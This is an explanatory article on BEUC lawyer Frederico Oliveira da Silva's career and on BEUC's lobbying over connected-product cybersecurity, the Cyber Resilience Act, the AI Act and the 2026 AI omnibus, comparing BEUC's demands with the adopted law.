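# Frederico Oliveira da Silva: career and AI policy work at BEUC

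## Legal training, career and role at BEUC

Frederico Oliveira da Silva is a lawyer who has represented consumers' interests in European Union digital policy at BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation in Brussels. He was a senior legal officer there and, by 2024, deputy head of digital policy. He has worked on artificial intelligence, intellectual property and, for a time, cybersecurity. His name is on BEUC papers about the security of connected products (2019) and the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence (2021). Most public information about his career comes from short biographies that he or BEUC supplied to conferences, several of them undated.

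### What BEUC is

BEUC (Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs) is made up of consumer organisations, including Which? in the United Kingdom and Altroconsumo in Italy. It has 42 members from 31 countries and more than 50 staff in Brussels, according to its *Who we are* page.

Consumer groups from the six countries of the European Economic Community founded BEUC in March 1962. The Community's agriculture commissioner, Sicco Mansholt, had urged them to unite, warning that the common market protected consumers less well than producers. In the 1960s BEUC had no paid staff and worked mainly on food prices, according to its anniversary history, *60 years young, 60 years strong* (2022). Its first joint product test, on aspirin, found similar quality but very different prices across countries. BEUC took up digital policy decades later and now covers it alongside energy, food, health and financial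 services.

Member organisations set BEUC's priorities at two General Assemblies a year and back any position it presents, according to BEUC's *How we work* page. The members are also meant to supply the evidence, through their daily contact with consumers and their analysis of consumers' problems, according to BEUC's *Mission and vision* statement. So when Oliveira da Silva speaks for BEUC, he is presenting an agreed position, which may not match his private opinion on every point.

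BEUC's income in 2024 was €6,812,002. An EU operating grant supplied 35.2% of it, foundations 29.9%, membership fees 27.6% and EU-funded projects 4.5%, according to BEUC's *Financial Information* page. Each full member pays 0.45% of its own income, so richer organisations pay more than poorer ones. BEUC takes no corporate money. Under the rules in *How we are funded*, it automatically refuses a funder whose board members have strong corporate ties.

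The EU still provides about 40% of the budget, and BEUC lobbies its institutions, so it is fair to ask how independent BEUC can be. In its anniversary history, BEUC answers that the grant pays for an independent consumer voice against much better-resourced corporate lobbies. The grant has not stopped BEUC from criticising the EU institutions. In May 2026 they agreed the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, and BEUC attacked the deal the same day in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026).

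### How the EU makes a law, and where a lobbyist comes in

An EU law normally starts with the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has the near-exclusive right to propose one. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Each works out its own amended version. Negotiators from both bodies then agree on a common text in meetings called trilogues, with the Commission taking part. Parliament and Council must each formally adopt the result. A regulation, like the AI Act, applies directly across the EU, while a directive takes effect through national laws that each member state passes.

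Lobbying begins before the Commission proposes a law, with efforts to persuade its officials that a problem exists and needs one. In 2024 the Commission published a review of whether EU consumer law still protects people online. According to BEUC's *Annual report 2024*, the review contained more than 30 references to BEUC's work.

Once the Commission has published a proposal, BEUC typically responds with a position paper that explains what it wants changed and why. The cover lists a staff member as contact. These papers are the main written record of a legal officer's work, and they are the basis for two of the three policy files in Oliveira da Silva's public record. Staff also take a paper's demands to members of the European Parliament and to national officials while they are still drafting.

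By the trilogue stage, a lobbyist mostly argues for one existing version of a law over another. The journalist Thomas Mangin reported in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations* that BEUC backed Parliament's approach over the Council's in July 2023, during the AI Act negotiations. On one point, BEUC preferred neither amended version. It asked the negotiators to return to the original proposal for deciding which AI systems count as high-risk, the category that carries the Act's main duties. In *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026), BEUC takes the same approach topic by topic. On transparency requirements, for example, it sides with Parliament and asks for them to apply by November 2026.

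BEUC's work continues after a law is adopted, because the law still needs technical standards and enforcement. From 2022 to 2024, BEUC and ANEC, its sister organisation for technical standards, ran a project to give civil society groups more influence over AI standards. A 2020 directive also allows representative actions, in which qualified bodies such as consumer organisations sue on behalf of many consumers and can claim compensation for them. In 2024, BEUC trained consumer and digital rights groups to use the AI Act as a basis for such cases.

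By its own count, BEUC had one meeting with a commissioner in 2024, eight with directors-general or their deputies, and 169 with other Commission staff. A legal officer's natural counterparts are in the last group. All of this work officially counts as lobbying, and BEUC is on the EU's public register of lobbyists, the Transparency Register. The register's *Guidelines* define lobbying to cover any activity that aims to influence how the EU institutions form policy, carry it out or take decisions.

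### Education and posts

The fullest account of his career is the *Speaker profile* from the European Internet Forum, a discussion forum led by members of the European Parliament. He studied law at the University of Lisbon and the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. He also has a master's degree in EU law from the College of Europe in Bruges, a postgraduate school with many graduates in the EU institutions and in lobbying. Before BEUC he worked at a law firm in Lisbon and at a public affairs consultancy in Brussels, a type of firm that does lobbying and political advice. The profile includes neither the firms' names nor any dates. He speaks Portuguese, English and French, and teaches a course on European consumer policy as a part-time visiting lecturer at Sciences Po Lille, a French school of political studies.

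That profile lists him as a senior legal officer for artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and intellectual property. The *Oliveira da Silva* page of CPDP, an annual Brussels conference on privacy and data protection, lists the same title and subjects. The *Frederico Oliveira da Silva* page of the DIGITAL SME Summit, an event for small technology companies, lists him as deputy head of digital policy and omits cybersecurity from his portfolio.

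Only the last of these has a firm date. The DIGITAL SME Summit lists him as deputy head among its 2024 speakers. His summit biography lists more than seven years in public affairs and his European Internet Forum profile more than six, so the forum profile is probably about a year older, from around 2023. That assumes somebody updated the number each time, and people do reuse old biographies. Both texts give BEUC 46 members in 32 countries, but BEUC used the same figure in its 2022 anniversary history, so it does little to narrow the date.

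None of the biographies gives the date he joined BEUC. Counting back seven years from 2024 puts the start of his public affairs career in about 2017 or a little earlier, but those years probably include his time at the consultancy. He was at BEUC by 2019, when the cybersecurity paper came out, so he most likely joined in the second half of the 2010s.

Cybersecurity is probably missing because responsibility for it passed between Oliveira da Silva and a colleague, Cláudio Teixeira, though BEUC has not said so. An early *Speaker profile* of Teixeira from the European Internet Forum, when he was a legal officer, describes him as handling cybersecurity for BEUC and working on the Cyber Resilience Act, the 2024 regulation that sets security requirements for products with digital elements.

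Intellectual property stands out in his portfolio because no paper on it carries his name. The obvious candidate is BEUC's *An EU repair clause*, published on 9 June 2023, which argued for removing intellectual property barriers to competition in spare parts to make repairs cheaper. Its subject and date fit him, but there are no good grounds for crediting it to him. BEUC's page for the paper lists no contact, and the contact for a related BEUC paper from that December, *How to deliver a right to repair to European consumers*, is his colleague Patrycja Gautier.

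Oliveira da Silva's last dated post is deputy head of digital policy, in 2024, and no public source establishes what he has done since. By 2026 Teixeira had become BEUC's head of digital policy, with artificial intelligence among his subjects, according to a newer *Speaker profile* from the European Internet Forum and the *Cláudio Teixeira* page of CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. Neither profile mentions Oliveira da Silva, who could still be deputy head. The profiles are also unreliable about earlier years. According to both, Teixeira has led BEUC's work on AI since 2021, but BEUC's AI Act paper of October 2021 lists Oliveira da Silva and another colleague as contacts, and AI was still in Oliveira da Silva's portfolio in 2024. The profiles probably attach Teixeira's current list of subjects to the year he joined.

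### Conferences and the press

His public appearances have mostly been before specialists. At CPDP he was on a panel called "Regulating AI through AI", organised by the University of Haifa's Center for Cyber, Law and Policy. According to CPDP's *Regulating AI through AI*, the panel's subject was whether AI could help enforce the law, for example by monitoring online platforms or automatically checking whether companies comply. This is a practical question for a consumer organisation, which spends much of its time complaining that authorities enforce too little. There is no record of what he said.

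He also spoke at the AI Regulation Forum, in a session on how regulators were approaching generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and whether it needed its own rules. Informa Connect's *Frederico Oliveira da Silva* page lists him as senior legal officer but gives no year. The session probably took place in 2023 or later, since generative AI became a pressing matter for EU lawmakers only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If so, he was promoted to deputy head between that session and the 2024 summit.

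The general press has hardly quoted Oliveira da Silva. His one known interview is with the technology news site TechCrunch, on liability for AI. This is weak evidence about his standing, because BEUC's directors usually speak for it. BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers*, which criticised the AI Act, quoted Ursula Pachl, the deputy director general. She was in charge of digital policy at BEUC, according to Principles for Data Economy's *Ursula Pachl* biography. The new director general, Agustín Reyna, gave Euronews BEUC's view of AI in an August 2024 interview, reported by Armangau and Kroet (2024) in *New head of consumer group has AI, telco regulations in sights*. That year BEUC gave 56 media interviews and its staff spoke at 231 public events, the kind of event where Oliveira da Silva appears.

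### What a name on a paper proves

Much of Oliveira da Silva's record consists of BEUC papers. The cover of *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021) lists him and Kasper Drazewski as contacts for questions about the paper, and lists no authors. He very probably wrote some of it, and perhaps most of it, but colleagues and directors may have written or rewritten any given passage, and BEUC's members had to be able to support the result. It is therefore safest to attribute the demands in these papers to BEUC, on files that he handled, and to use "he argued" only for words he spoke or signed himself.

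Claims about influence need even more caution, because a demand may appear in a BEUC paper and later in the law without the paper having influenced the law. Other groups may have asked for the same thing, or lawmakers may have wanted it from the start. Influence is especially hard to judge in the trilogue, where Parliament's negotiators would defend a clause Parliament had already voted for whether or not BEUC backed it. In its 2024 annual report, BEUC called itself "instrumental" in securing consumers' choice between repair and replacement under the EU's right-to-repair rules. It may well have been, but an annual report is also written for members and funders, so it does not settle the question. Better evidence would be a lawmaker crediting the paper, or distinctive wording from the paper appearing in the legal text. Without such evidence, a match between the paper and the law shows only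 that BEUC got what it asked for.

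## Cybersecurity of connected products: the 2019 paper and the law that followed

ANEC and BEUC published *Keeping Consumers Secure* on 5 November 2019. It is the only cybersecurity paper with Oliveira da Silva's name on it, and he is its sole named contact. ANEC (the European Association for the Co-ordination of Consumer Representation in Standardisation) represents consumers in the bodies that write technical standards. BEUC alone makes most of the paper's demands, and ANEC joins only in those on standards.

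The main demand was a single EU law with minimum security requirements for all connected consumer products, from toys to door locks, and for the apps and cloud services they rely on. In 2024 the EU adopted such a law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

### The gap in EU law

Several EU laws already touched on the security of connected products in 2019, but BEUC argued that none of them did the job.

Product safety law required manufacturers to sell only safe products, but authorities generally took "safe" to mean that a product would not injure or poison anyone, so a doll that let strangers talk to a child could count as safe. German authorities relied on an anti-espionage law when they told parents to destroy such a doll, and owners who kept it could be liable themselves. Iceland's consumer authority read safety law more broadly and treated security flaws in a children's smartwatch as a safety risk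 that justified taking the watch off the market. BEUC urged other authorities to do the same, but thought a new law would give more certainty. The Icelandic case suggests that the gap in protection came partly from how authorities read the existing rules.

The Cybersecurity Act, which took effect in June 2019, created a framework for EU security certificates. The certificates were voluntary, so a manufacturer with poor security could choose not to apply for one.

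The Radio Equipment Directive covered most wireless products and contained clauses on privacy and fraud, but these had no effect until the Commission adopted a further legal act. BEUC wanted that act as a stopgap, and the Commission had adopted it by May 2022. The directive still did not cover products that connect only by cable. It also focused on the moment of sale, although a secure product can become insecure later if someone discovers a new flaw.

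Data protection law required companies to secure the personal data they processed. Authorities could order companies to stop processing that data, but could not use the law to remove a product from sale, and some connected products processed no personal data. Product liability law dated from 1985, and it was unclear whether it covered security failures.

BEUC also argued that the market had not solved the problem because manufacturers wanted to release products quickly, makers of dolls and toothbrushes had little security expertise, and unclear liability gave manufacturers little financial reason to improve. Buyers did not push them to improve either. In a UK government survey cited in the paper, 72% of people who did not rank security among their top four considerations expected devices on sale to have it built in.

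### What the device tests found

Most of the paper's evidence on products comes from tests by BEUC's member organisations. The earliest is the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016), which covered three talking toys: the doll My Friend Cayla, the robot i-Que and Hello Barbie. The council chose Cayla and i-Que because most major Norwegian toy shops sold them, and Hello Barbie because the brand was so well known, although only North American shops stocked the doll. Cayla and i-Que had practically no built-in security, and anyone could use their microphones and speakers without touching the toys. According to Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016), the technical study behind the report, connecting to either toy only required searching for nearby Bluetooth devices. All three toys did encrypt children's recordings before uploading them.

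The security company Mnemonic tested four children's smartwatches for the Norwegian Consumer Council's *#WatchOut* (2017). The watches, which the council bought in Norwegian shops, let parents call their children and track their location. Mnemonic found critical flaws in three. Two of these let an attacker take over the app, see where a child was and had been, and contact the child without the parents knowing. The SOS button on one watch sometimes did not work. Two sellers soon reported that they had fixed everything, but the council's *Critical security flaws remain in smartwatches for kids* (2017) found the flaws as bad as before, and in one case worse.

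In May 2018 the Belgian organisation Test Achats equipped a house with 19 popular smart devices, including a door lock, an alarm system, a fridge, a printer and a robot vacuum cleaner. It challenged two ethical hackers to find weaknesses. According to the 2019 paper, they found vulnerabilities in more than half of the devices within five days. They could watch the alarm system's camera images remotely, disconnect its sensors and mute the smoke detector.

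BEUC has reported this result inconsistently. Its November 2018 factsheet, *How the EU can make smart products consumer-proof*, gives the figure as "nearly half", while *Cyber Resilience Act*, its 2022 response to a Commission consultation, gives it as half. With 19 devices, the difference could be a single device, so the discrepancy is minor.

Other members got similar results. In the UK, Which? found at least one flaw in eight of 15 appliances, and in the Netherlands Consumentenbond found inadequate encryption in five of nine smart home apps. Test Achats repeated its exercise in 2021 with 16 devices and found 54 vulnerabilities. Ten of the devices had a serious or critical one.

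### What such tests can show about the market

These tests show that existing law had not kept products with serious flaws off the market. Many of the flaws were basic, such as a missing password, so exploiting them took little skill. A result can also apply to far more products than the testers bought. One watch in the Norwegian tests used an app called SeTracker, which had more than 4.2 million downloads and also controlled many other brands of watch. As far as the Norwegian Consumer Council could tell, all of those watches had the same weaknesses.

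The tests cannot show what share of the market was insecure, because the samples were small and the testers did not choose them at random. Even if the 19 Belgian devices had been a random sample, ten failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 30% to 75%.

Some later studies deliberately favoured products likely to have poor security. Euroconsumers' *Five long years of the Hackable Home* (2023) reported 61 vulnerabilities in 17 devices, but ten of the devices came from cheaper, lesser-known brands and the other seven were no longer supported by their manufacturers. Which? found 37 vulnerabilities in eight devices, most of which were also unsupported. Testing such devices is a sensible way to study what happens when updates stop, but it provides little evidence about the average new product.

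The Dutch telecoms regulator found similar problems in its own tests. Many devices had poorly secured connections and unsafe default settings, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable. Five devices were relatively safe, including a thermostat and a baby monitor with no security problems, which shows that good security was possible at the time.

In 2022 BEUC claimed that there had been "no real improvements" between 2016 and 2021. The evidence for this is weak, because the testers examined different products each time. But BEUC's case for a minimum standard depended only on whether a substantial number of products fell below it and buyers could not tell which ones, not on a trend or an exact failure rate. The failure rate matters more for judging whether the benefits justify the cost to every manufacturer, including the careful ones.

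### The demands and the Cyber Resilience Act

BEUC had already called for a single law in its November 2018 factsheet, before Oliveira da Silva's paper came out. In September 2019, *Consumers and IoT security* (Lynch, Pachl and colleagues, 2019) presented the view of an expert group advising ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. BEUC's Ursula Pachl led the drafting. The group wanted mandatory security "by default and by design", according to BEUC's *ENISA advisory group points to lack of security in consumer IoT*. Oliveira da Silva's November 2019 paper added a detailed list of what the law should contain.

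The Act's scope is wider than BEUC had requested. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it covers hardware and software for businesses as well as consumers.

**Security updates.** BEUC wanted updates for a minimum period based on the product's lifespan and consumers' expectations, with the end date clear at purchase. The Act is very close to this. Manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends, and each update must remain available for at least ten years. The weak point is that manufacturers set the support period themselves and may take their competitors' periods into account. If market data suggests that periods are too short, the Commission can set a minimum for a product category.

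The Act treats automatic updates differently from the paper. BEUC would have allowed them only in exceptional cases, such as a safety risk in a self-driving car. The Act makes them the default but lets users turn them off. This gives consumers less control but probably protects more of them because, as BEUC pointed out, few people know how to update their own router.

BEUC asked for a unique and sufficiently complex default password on every product that uses one, and for encryption of data in storage and in transit. The Act's first annex requires products to protect against unauthorised access and keep data confidential, and mentions authentication and encryption as ways to do this. It does not require unique default passwords, so the details will depend largely on technical standards.

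BEUC wanted manufacturers to inform users of serious breaches without undue delay. Under the Act, manufacturers must inform affected users when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has occurred. The Act sets no fixed deadline for informing users, but manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the fuller notification.

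**Removal of insecure products.** The 2019 paper criticised the continued sale of connected toys with known flaws two years after the Norwegian campaign, and noted that shops which had withdrawn them had done so voluntarily. The Act requires manufacturers to fix, withdraw or recall non-compliant products, and national authorities can order them to do so.

BEUC got only part of what it wanted on compensation. The Act amends the EU directive on representative actions so that consumer organisations can bring such actions when a manufacturer breaks the rules, but it does not create its own right to damages. To claim damages, consumers have to rely on other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive, which the EU replaced in 2024.

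BEUC also wanted consumers to have a right to repair and modify a product's software once the manufacturer stops supporting it. The Act's list of manufacturers' duties includes no such requirement.

### Stricter checks for sensitive products

For most products, manufacturers carry out the conformity assessment themselves before sale. The Act has stricter rules for "important" products, which include smart door locks, security cameras, baby monitors, alarm systems, wearables for children, and connected toys that can speak, film or track location. These rules would cover Cayla, the Norwegian watches, and the door lock and alarm system in the Belgian house, but not its fridge, printer or vacuum cleaner.

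The stricter rules do not always require independent assessment. All of these consumer products are in the lower of two classes, where a manufacturer that fully applies an official EU standard can still assess its own products. The quality of the standards therefore matters. In 2019 ANEC and BEUC had asked for standards with clear and unambiguous requirements, and complained that one of the first European standards on the subject consisted mostly of recommendations.

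BEUC's *More cybersecure products* credits tests by the organisation's members with helping to persuade the European Parliament to put consumer products on the list. That is plausible, since the list covers several of the products they tested, and as late as September 2023 Euroconsumers was complaining that the vast majority of connected consumer devices were missing from it. But BEUC is describing its own success and cites no lawmaker who confirms it.

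### The cost of long support, and when the rules apply

The app developer Ron Elemans, quoted in Tsai's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), complained that developers must provide free security updates for at least five years without changing the operating system requirements, and that this period restarts every time somebody buys a particular version of an app. A small developer could therefore have to maintain several old versions at once.

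The final text addresses part of this. Developers are allowed to fix only the latest version if users of older versions can get it free, without paying for other hardware or software to run it. This does not help if the new version needs a newer phone, so Elemans's point about operating systems is still valid. But it is one developer's view, and larger companies may have had other priorities.

The EU also gave companies three years to prepare. The Act entered into force in December 2024, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). The rules for the outside bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026. The reporting duties followed on 11 September, The Brussels Times reported in *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). As of December 2026, manufacturers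 must report attacks on their products, but the Act does not yet require them to make those products secure or support them for five years.

### A new contact from 2022

Oliveira da Silva's name does not appear in BEUC's later work on the Act. BEUC's consultation response of 25 May 2022, written before the Commission published its proposal, lists Cláudio Teixeira as the contact. In it, BEUC asked for mandatory certification of high-risk products, which it had not done in the 2019 paper. Of the demands in the two papers, this is the closest to the Act's stricter checks.

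The response also reuses parts of the 2019 paper almost word for word, including the explanation of why makers of toothbrushes and dolls neglect security. BEUC's lobbying on the Act therefore drew on some of the work on Oliveira da Silva's file. It is not known whether he took part in that lobbying himself.

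## The AI Act: the 2021 position paper and what became law

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The same day, BEUC's director general, Monique Goyens, said the proposal fell short on consumer protection, in *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021). BEUC made its detailed argument on 7 October in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer*, a 36-page paper for which Oliveira da Silva and Drazewski were the contacts.

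In the paper, BEUC supported a law with stricter rules for riskier systems. But it also wanted some binding rules for all AI, more outright bans, and rights that consumers could exercise themselves. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. The Act fully met two of the twelve demands compared below.

### Few duties, and little room for national law

The proposal banned four practices and put most of its duties on high-risk systems. A system was high-risk if it was part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed an outside check under EU product law, or if its use was listed in Annex III, which included credit scoring and recruitment. Nearly all other systems were covered by a few transparency rules and voluntary codes of conduct. BEUC objected that the high-risk rules left out virtual assistants, smart meters, most AI-powered toys and the systems that choose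 what people see on social media.

National parliaments might have filled the gap, but BEUC feared that the proposal would stop them. The argument has three steps:

1. The definition of an AI system was very broad. It included software built with machine learning, logic-based methods or statistics.
2. The proposal's first recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, ruled out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the regulation explicitly allowed them.
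3. The EU would therefore set almost no rules for most AI systems while also preventing member states from setting their own.

If a country had required audits of social media recommendation systems, a company could have cited the proposal to challenge the national law, even though the proposal contained no such requirement. BEUC drew on work by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who had analysed the same problem.

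The recital could have blocked stricter national rules, but recitals are not binding on their own, and a court could decide that the regulation blocks national rules only on matters it regulates. BEUC asked for the recital to let member states go further in the public interest. The adopted Act keeps the restrictive sentence. It lets countries protect workers more strongly but has no similar exception for consumers.

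BEUC proposed instead that every provider assess its own system and classify it as high, medium or low risk, taking into account economic harm and harm to society. All systems would have to be fair, transparent, safe and non-discriminatory. Medium-risk systems would also be subject to record-keeping and reporting requirements, and high-risk systems would face the strictest duties. This approach would have adapted more easily to new uses of AI, but every developer would have had to do an assessment, and the paper contains no estimate of the cost.

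### The consumer survey

BEUC supported its case with a 2020 survey that its members ran in nine countries. In Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, 64% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that companies use AI to manipulate consumers' decisions. In Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden, 52% did. An average of 50% of respondents in the first group and 45% in the second had little trust that wearable devices protected their privacy.

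Large majorities of the same people thought AI could be useful for predicting traffic accidents (91%), health problems (87%) and financial problems (81%).

The paper does not give the sample size or explain how the organisers recruited respondents, so it is hard to tell how well the results represent each country. For the main question, the text says respondents agreed that companies manipulate decisions, while a highlighted box adds that companies "abuse personal data". If the question combined the two claims, some people may have agreed because of only one. Questions that ask people to agree with a statement also tend to produce more agreement than neutral ones.

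The survey is reasonable evidence that many consumers distrusted companies' use of AI, but it does not measure how often companies manipulate anyone. BEUC's legal argument about gaps in the proposal does not depend on the survey.

### What BEUC asked for and what it got

The table compares the paper's main demands with the Act as adopted in 2024, before the AI omnibus amended it.

| BEUC's demand in 2021 | The adopted AI Act | Outcome |
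|---|---|---|
| Binding common principles for all AI | Beyond high-risk AI, mainly bans, some transparency duties and voluntary codes (Articles 5, 50 and 95) | Not met |
| Freedom for member states to protect consumers more strongly | An exception for workers but not for consumers (recital 1 and Article 2(11)) | Not met |
| Ban on manipulation that causes economic harm | Ban where the harm is significant, which can include financial harm (Article 5(1)(a) and (b)) | Partly met |
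| Ban on all social scoring, including by companies | Ban covers companies, but only for certain kinds of unfair treatment (Article 5(1)(c)) | Partly met |
| Ban on emotion recognition, except for uses such as health and research | Ban only at work and in education (Article 5(1)(f)); other uses are high-risk (Annex III, point 1) | Partly met |
| Ban on companies using remote biometric identification in public spaces | No ban; this use is high-risk (Annex III, point 1) | Not met |
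| High-risk status for AI that prices insurance | Life and health insurance only (Annex III, point 5(c)) | Partly met |
| Outside assessment of all high-risk AI | Self-assessment for most uses on the high-risk list (Article 43) | Not met |
| Right to an explanation of any AI decision that affects a consumer | Right limited to significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems (Article 86) | Partly met |
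| Right to object to significant AI decisions and get human intervention | No such right, although high-risk systems must allow human oversight (Article 14) | Not met |
| Right to complain to a public authority | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain (Article 85) | Met |
| Representative actions | The Act is on the list of laws that such actions can enforce (Article 110) | Met |

BEUC got much of what it wanted on manipulation. The proposed ban covered only "subliminal" techniques intended to distort behaviour and likely to cause physical or psychological harm. BEUC pointed out that this would allow an AI system to exploit a gambling addiction for money, and that intent is very hard to prove. The final ban also covers deceptive techniques, applies even when distortion is the effect but not the aim, and can cover financial loss. But the harm must be "significant", so a trick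 that costs each of a million people a few euros might still be legal. The Act does not include BEUC's proposal to make companies prove that they had complied.

BEUC was worried about social scoring by companies as well as governments. It cited as an example an Airbnb patent for software that would use online data to judge whether a customer was trustworthy. The final ban applies to companies, but only if a score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. BEUC had wanted a ban regardless of context.

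BEUC cited the EU's data protection authorities, which had also called for bans on social scoring and emotion recognition.

BEUC's Ursula Pachl called the consumer protections in the political deal of December 2023 "underwhelming" but welcomed the ban on social scoring and the possibility of group court cases. The Act does not give consumers the right to compensation that BEUC had requested, so claims for damages depend on separate liability rules.

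### An example: pricing health insurance

An insurer might buy an AI system to set health insurance premiums. The system could use applicants' medical history, postcode and smartwatch data, and quote one woman twice the usual price.

The 2021 proposal would not have classed this system as high-risk, because its list of high-risk uses did not include insurance. Neither the developer nor the insurer would have had to test it for bias under the AI Act. The woman could have relied on data protection, insurance and equality law, including a right to contest some fully automated decisions, but the proposal would have given her no right to an explanation or to complain.

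Under BEUC's proposals, an outside body would have had to assess the system before it was sold, and the developer would have had to publish the results. The woman could have demanded an explanation, objected to the decision and asked for a person to intervene. If the system broke the rules, she could have claimed compensation, alone or with other customers.

The adopted Act is somewhere in between. It classes the system as high-risk, and the developer cannot use the exemption for low-risk uses because the system profiles individuals. The developer must manage risks, check the data for bias, allow human oversight and register the system, but can assess its own compliance. The insurer must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and tell applicants that it uses such a system. The woman can ask for an explanation of the system's role and complain to an authority, and a consumer organisation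 can bring a representative action. She is not entitled to a lower price, and the Act does not ban pricing based on health risk.

The high-risk rules would not apply if she were insuring a car or a home. This is a large gap because most of BEUC's evidence concerned such policies. BEUC cited home insurance premiums in the Netherlands that rose by up to 30% for some groups as insurers used more outside data, and higher UK car insurance quotes for people whose names suggested an ethnic minority background. *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection*, a BEUC leaflet from November 2022, uses the insurance example of a Dutch woman who pays more to insure her car because she lives in a poor neighbourhood. Pachl welcomed high-risk status for "insurance using AI" in December 2023, but the high-risk rules in the adopted text do not cover the leaflet's example.

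### The case for narrower rules and self-assessment

Industry groups wanted the Act to focus on a few risky uses. In July 2023 the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) asked for a tight definition of high-risk, partly to avoid overlaps with other laws (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The software industry group BSA (2023) supported the original proposal's risk-based approach, which BEUC considered far too narrow. The German AI Association warned of impractical rules, prohibitive costs and legal uncertainty. A rule for all AI would also cover spam filters and video games, which do little harm.

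BEUC answered that duties should increase with risk, so a harmless system would need to meet only basic principles. It also argued that a person harmed by AI does not care which category the system was in. That is a good argument for giving all victims a remedy, but a less convincing one for making every developer do paperwork in advance.

National governments also wanted a narrower high-risk category. Under the Council's version, a use on the high-risk list would not count as high-risk if the AI's output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted listed systems to count only if they posed a significant risk, and developers who thought theirs did not would have to notify an authority.

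BEUC opposed any such filter in its letter to policymakers, *AI Act* (2023), arguing that developers would decide for themselves whether the rules applied, which would put the more responsible ones at a disadvantage. More than 100 civil society groups had made the same case. The final Act has a filter, but developers who use it must register their systems, and they cannot use it for systems that profile people.

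The main argument against requiring outside assessment is in the Act's recitals. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety but much less with risks such as discrimination, so lawmakers limited their role, at least at first. Requiring outside approval before there are enough qualified assessors could delay useful products without making them much safer.

BEUC objected that self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company checking a system also wants to sell it quickly. It cited a survey in which independently checked products complied with the rules considerably more often than self-assessed ones. The survey came from the International Federation of Inspection Agencies, whose members sell such checks, so it is weak evidence. The conflict of interest exists regardless of the survey, but the quality of an outside check depends on the assessor's expertise.

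The Act requires an outside assessor for some biometric systems, mainly when the developer has not fully applied official standards. AI in regulated products follows the assessment rules for those products. Developers of most other listed systems, including those for insurance and credit, do their own assessments.

### Generative AI in 2023

The 2021 paper discussed general-purpose AI but came out a year before ChatGPT. *AI and Generative AI* (2023), BEUC's July paper for the trilogue, dealt with chatbots. BEUC wanted specific rules for all generative AI, including in everyday uses that were not high-risk. Companies deploying these systems would have to monitor their effects on consumers and publish risk assessments, including a short, less technical version, as Mangin reported. They would be allowed to market a system with a known risk only if they could reduce that risk.

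In its October letter, BEUC opposed limiting the rules to large companies, pointing out that few people had heard of OpenAI until recently. It repeated its concerns later that month in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023). BEUC and its members also asked authorities to investigate generative AI under existing law.

None of this work can be credited to Oliveira da Silva, although he spoke about generative AI at a conference. BEUC's web page for the July paper lists no staff contact. Pachl and senior digital policy officer Maryant Fernandez signed the October letter.

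The final Act regulates general-purpose models, the technology behind chatbots, whether or not their use is high-risk. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. BEUC complained that the Act did not require independent audits. The duties started in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

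### The AI omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that developers would use to comply were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). They did not publish the first standard, on quality management, until October 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, which would delay the high-risk rules and change several others.

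BEUC objected in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which lists Cláudio Teixeira, not Oliveira da Silva, as coordinator. The paper repeated a complaint that the companies asking for a delay were mainly responsible for the late standards. Its only source for this was an open letter opposing the delay.

The 2021 paper had already called the Act's reliance on standards an "essential flaw". BEUC and ANEC, who wrote that chapter together, worried that industry-dominated bodies would decide legal questions, such as which kinds of bias to prohibit. The standards were later delayed, which the two groups had not predicted, and this gave lawmakers a reason to delay the Act.

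Parliament adopted the omnibus on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The rules for uses on the high-risk list, including health insurance pricing, have been delayed to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, with an earlier start if standards were ready. BEUC opposed the delay but wanted any extension to have fixed dates. It got fixed dates, but they ruled out an earlier start. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2023) had asked for a 48-month transition. High-risk AI in products now has 48 months from the Act's entry into force, and the listed uses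 have 40.

The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start means more exempt systems. In *AI Omnibus*, its April 2026 paper for the negotiators, BEUC opposed extending this exemption.

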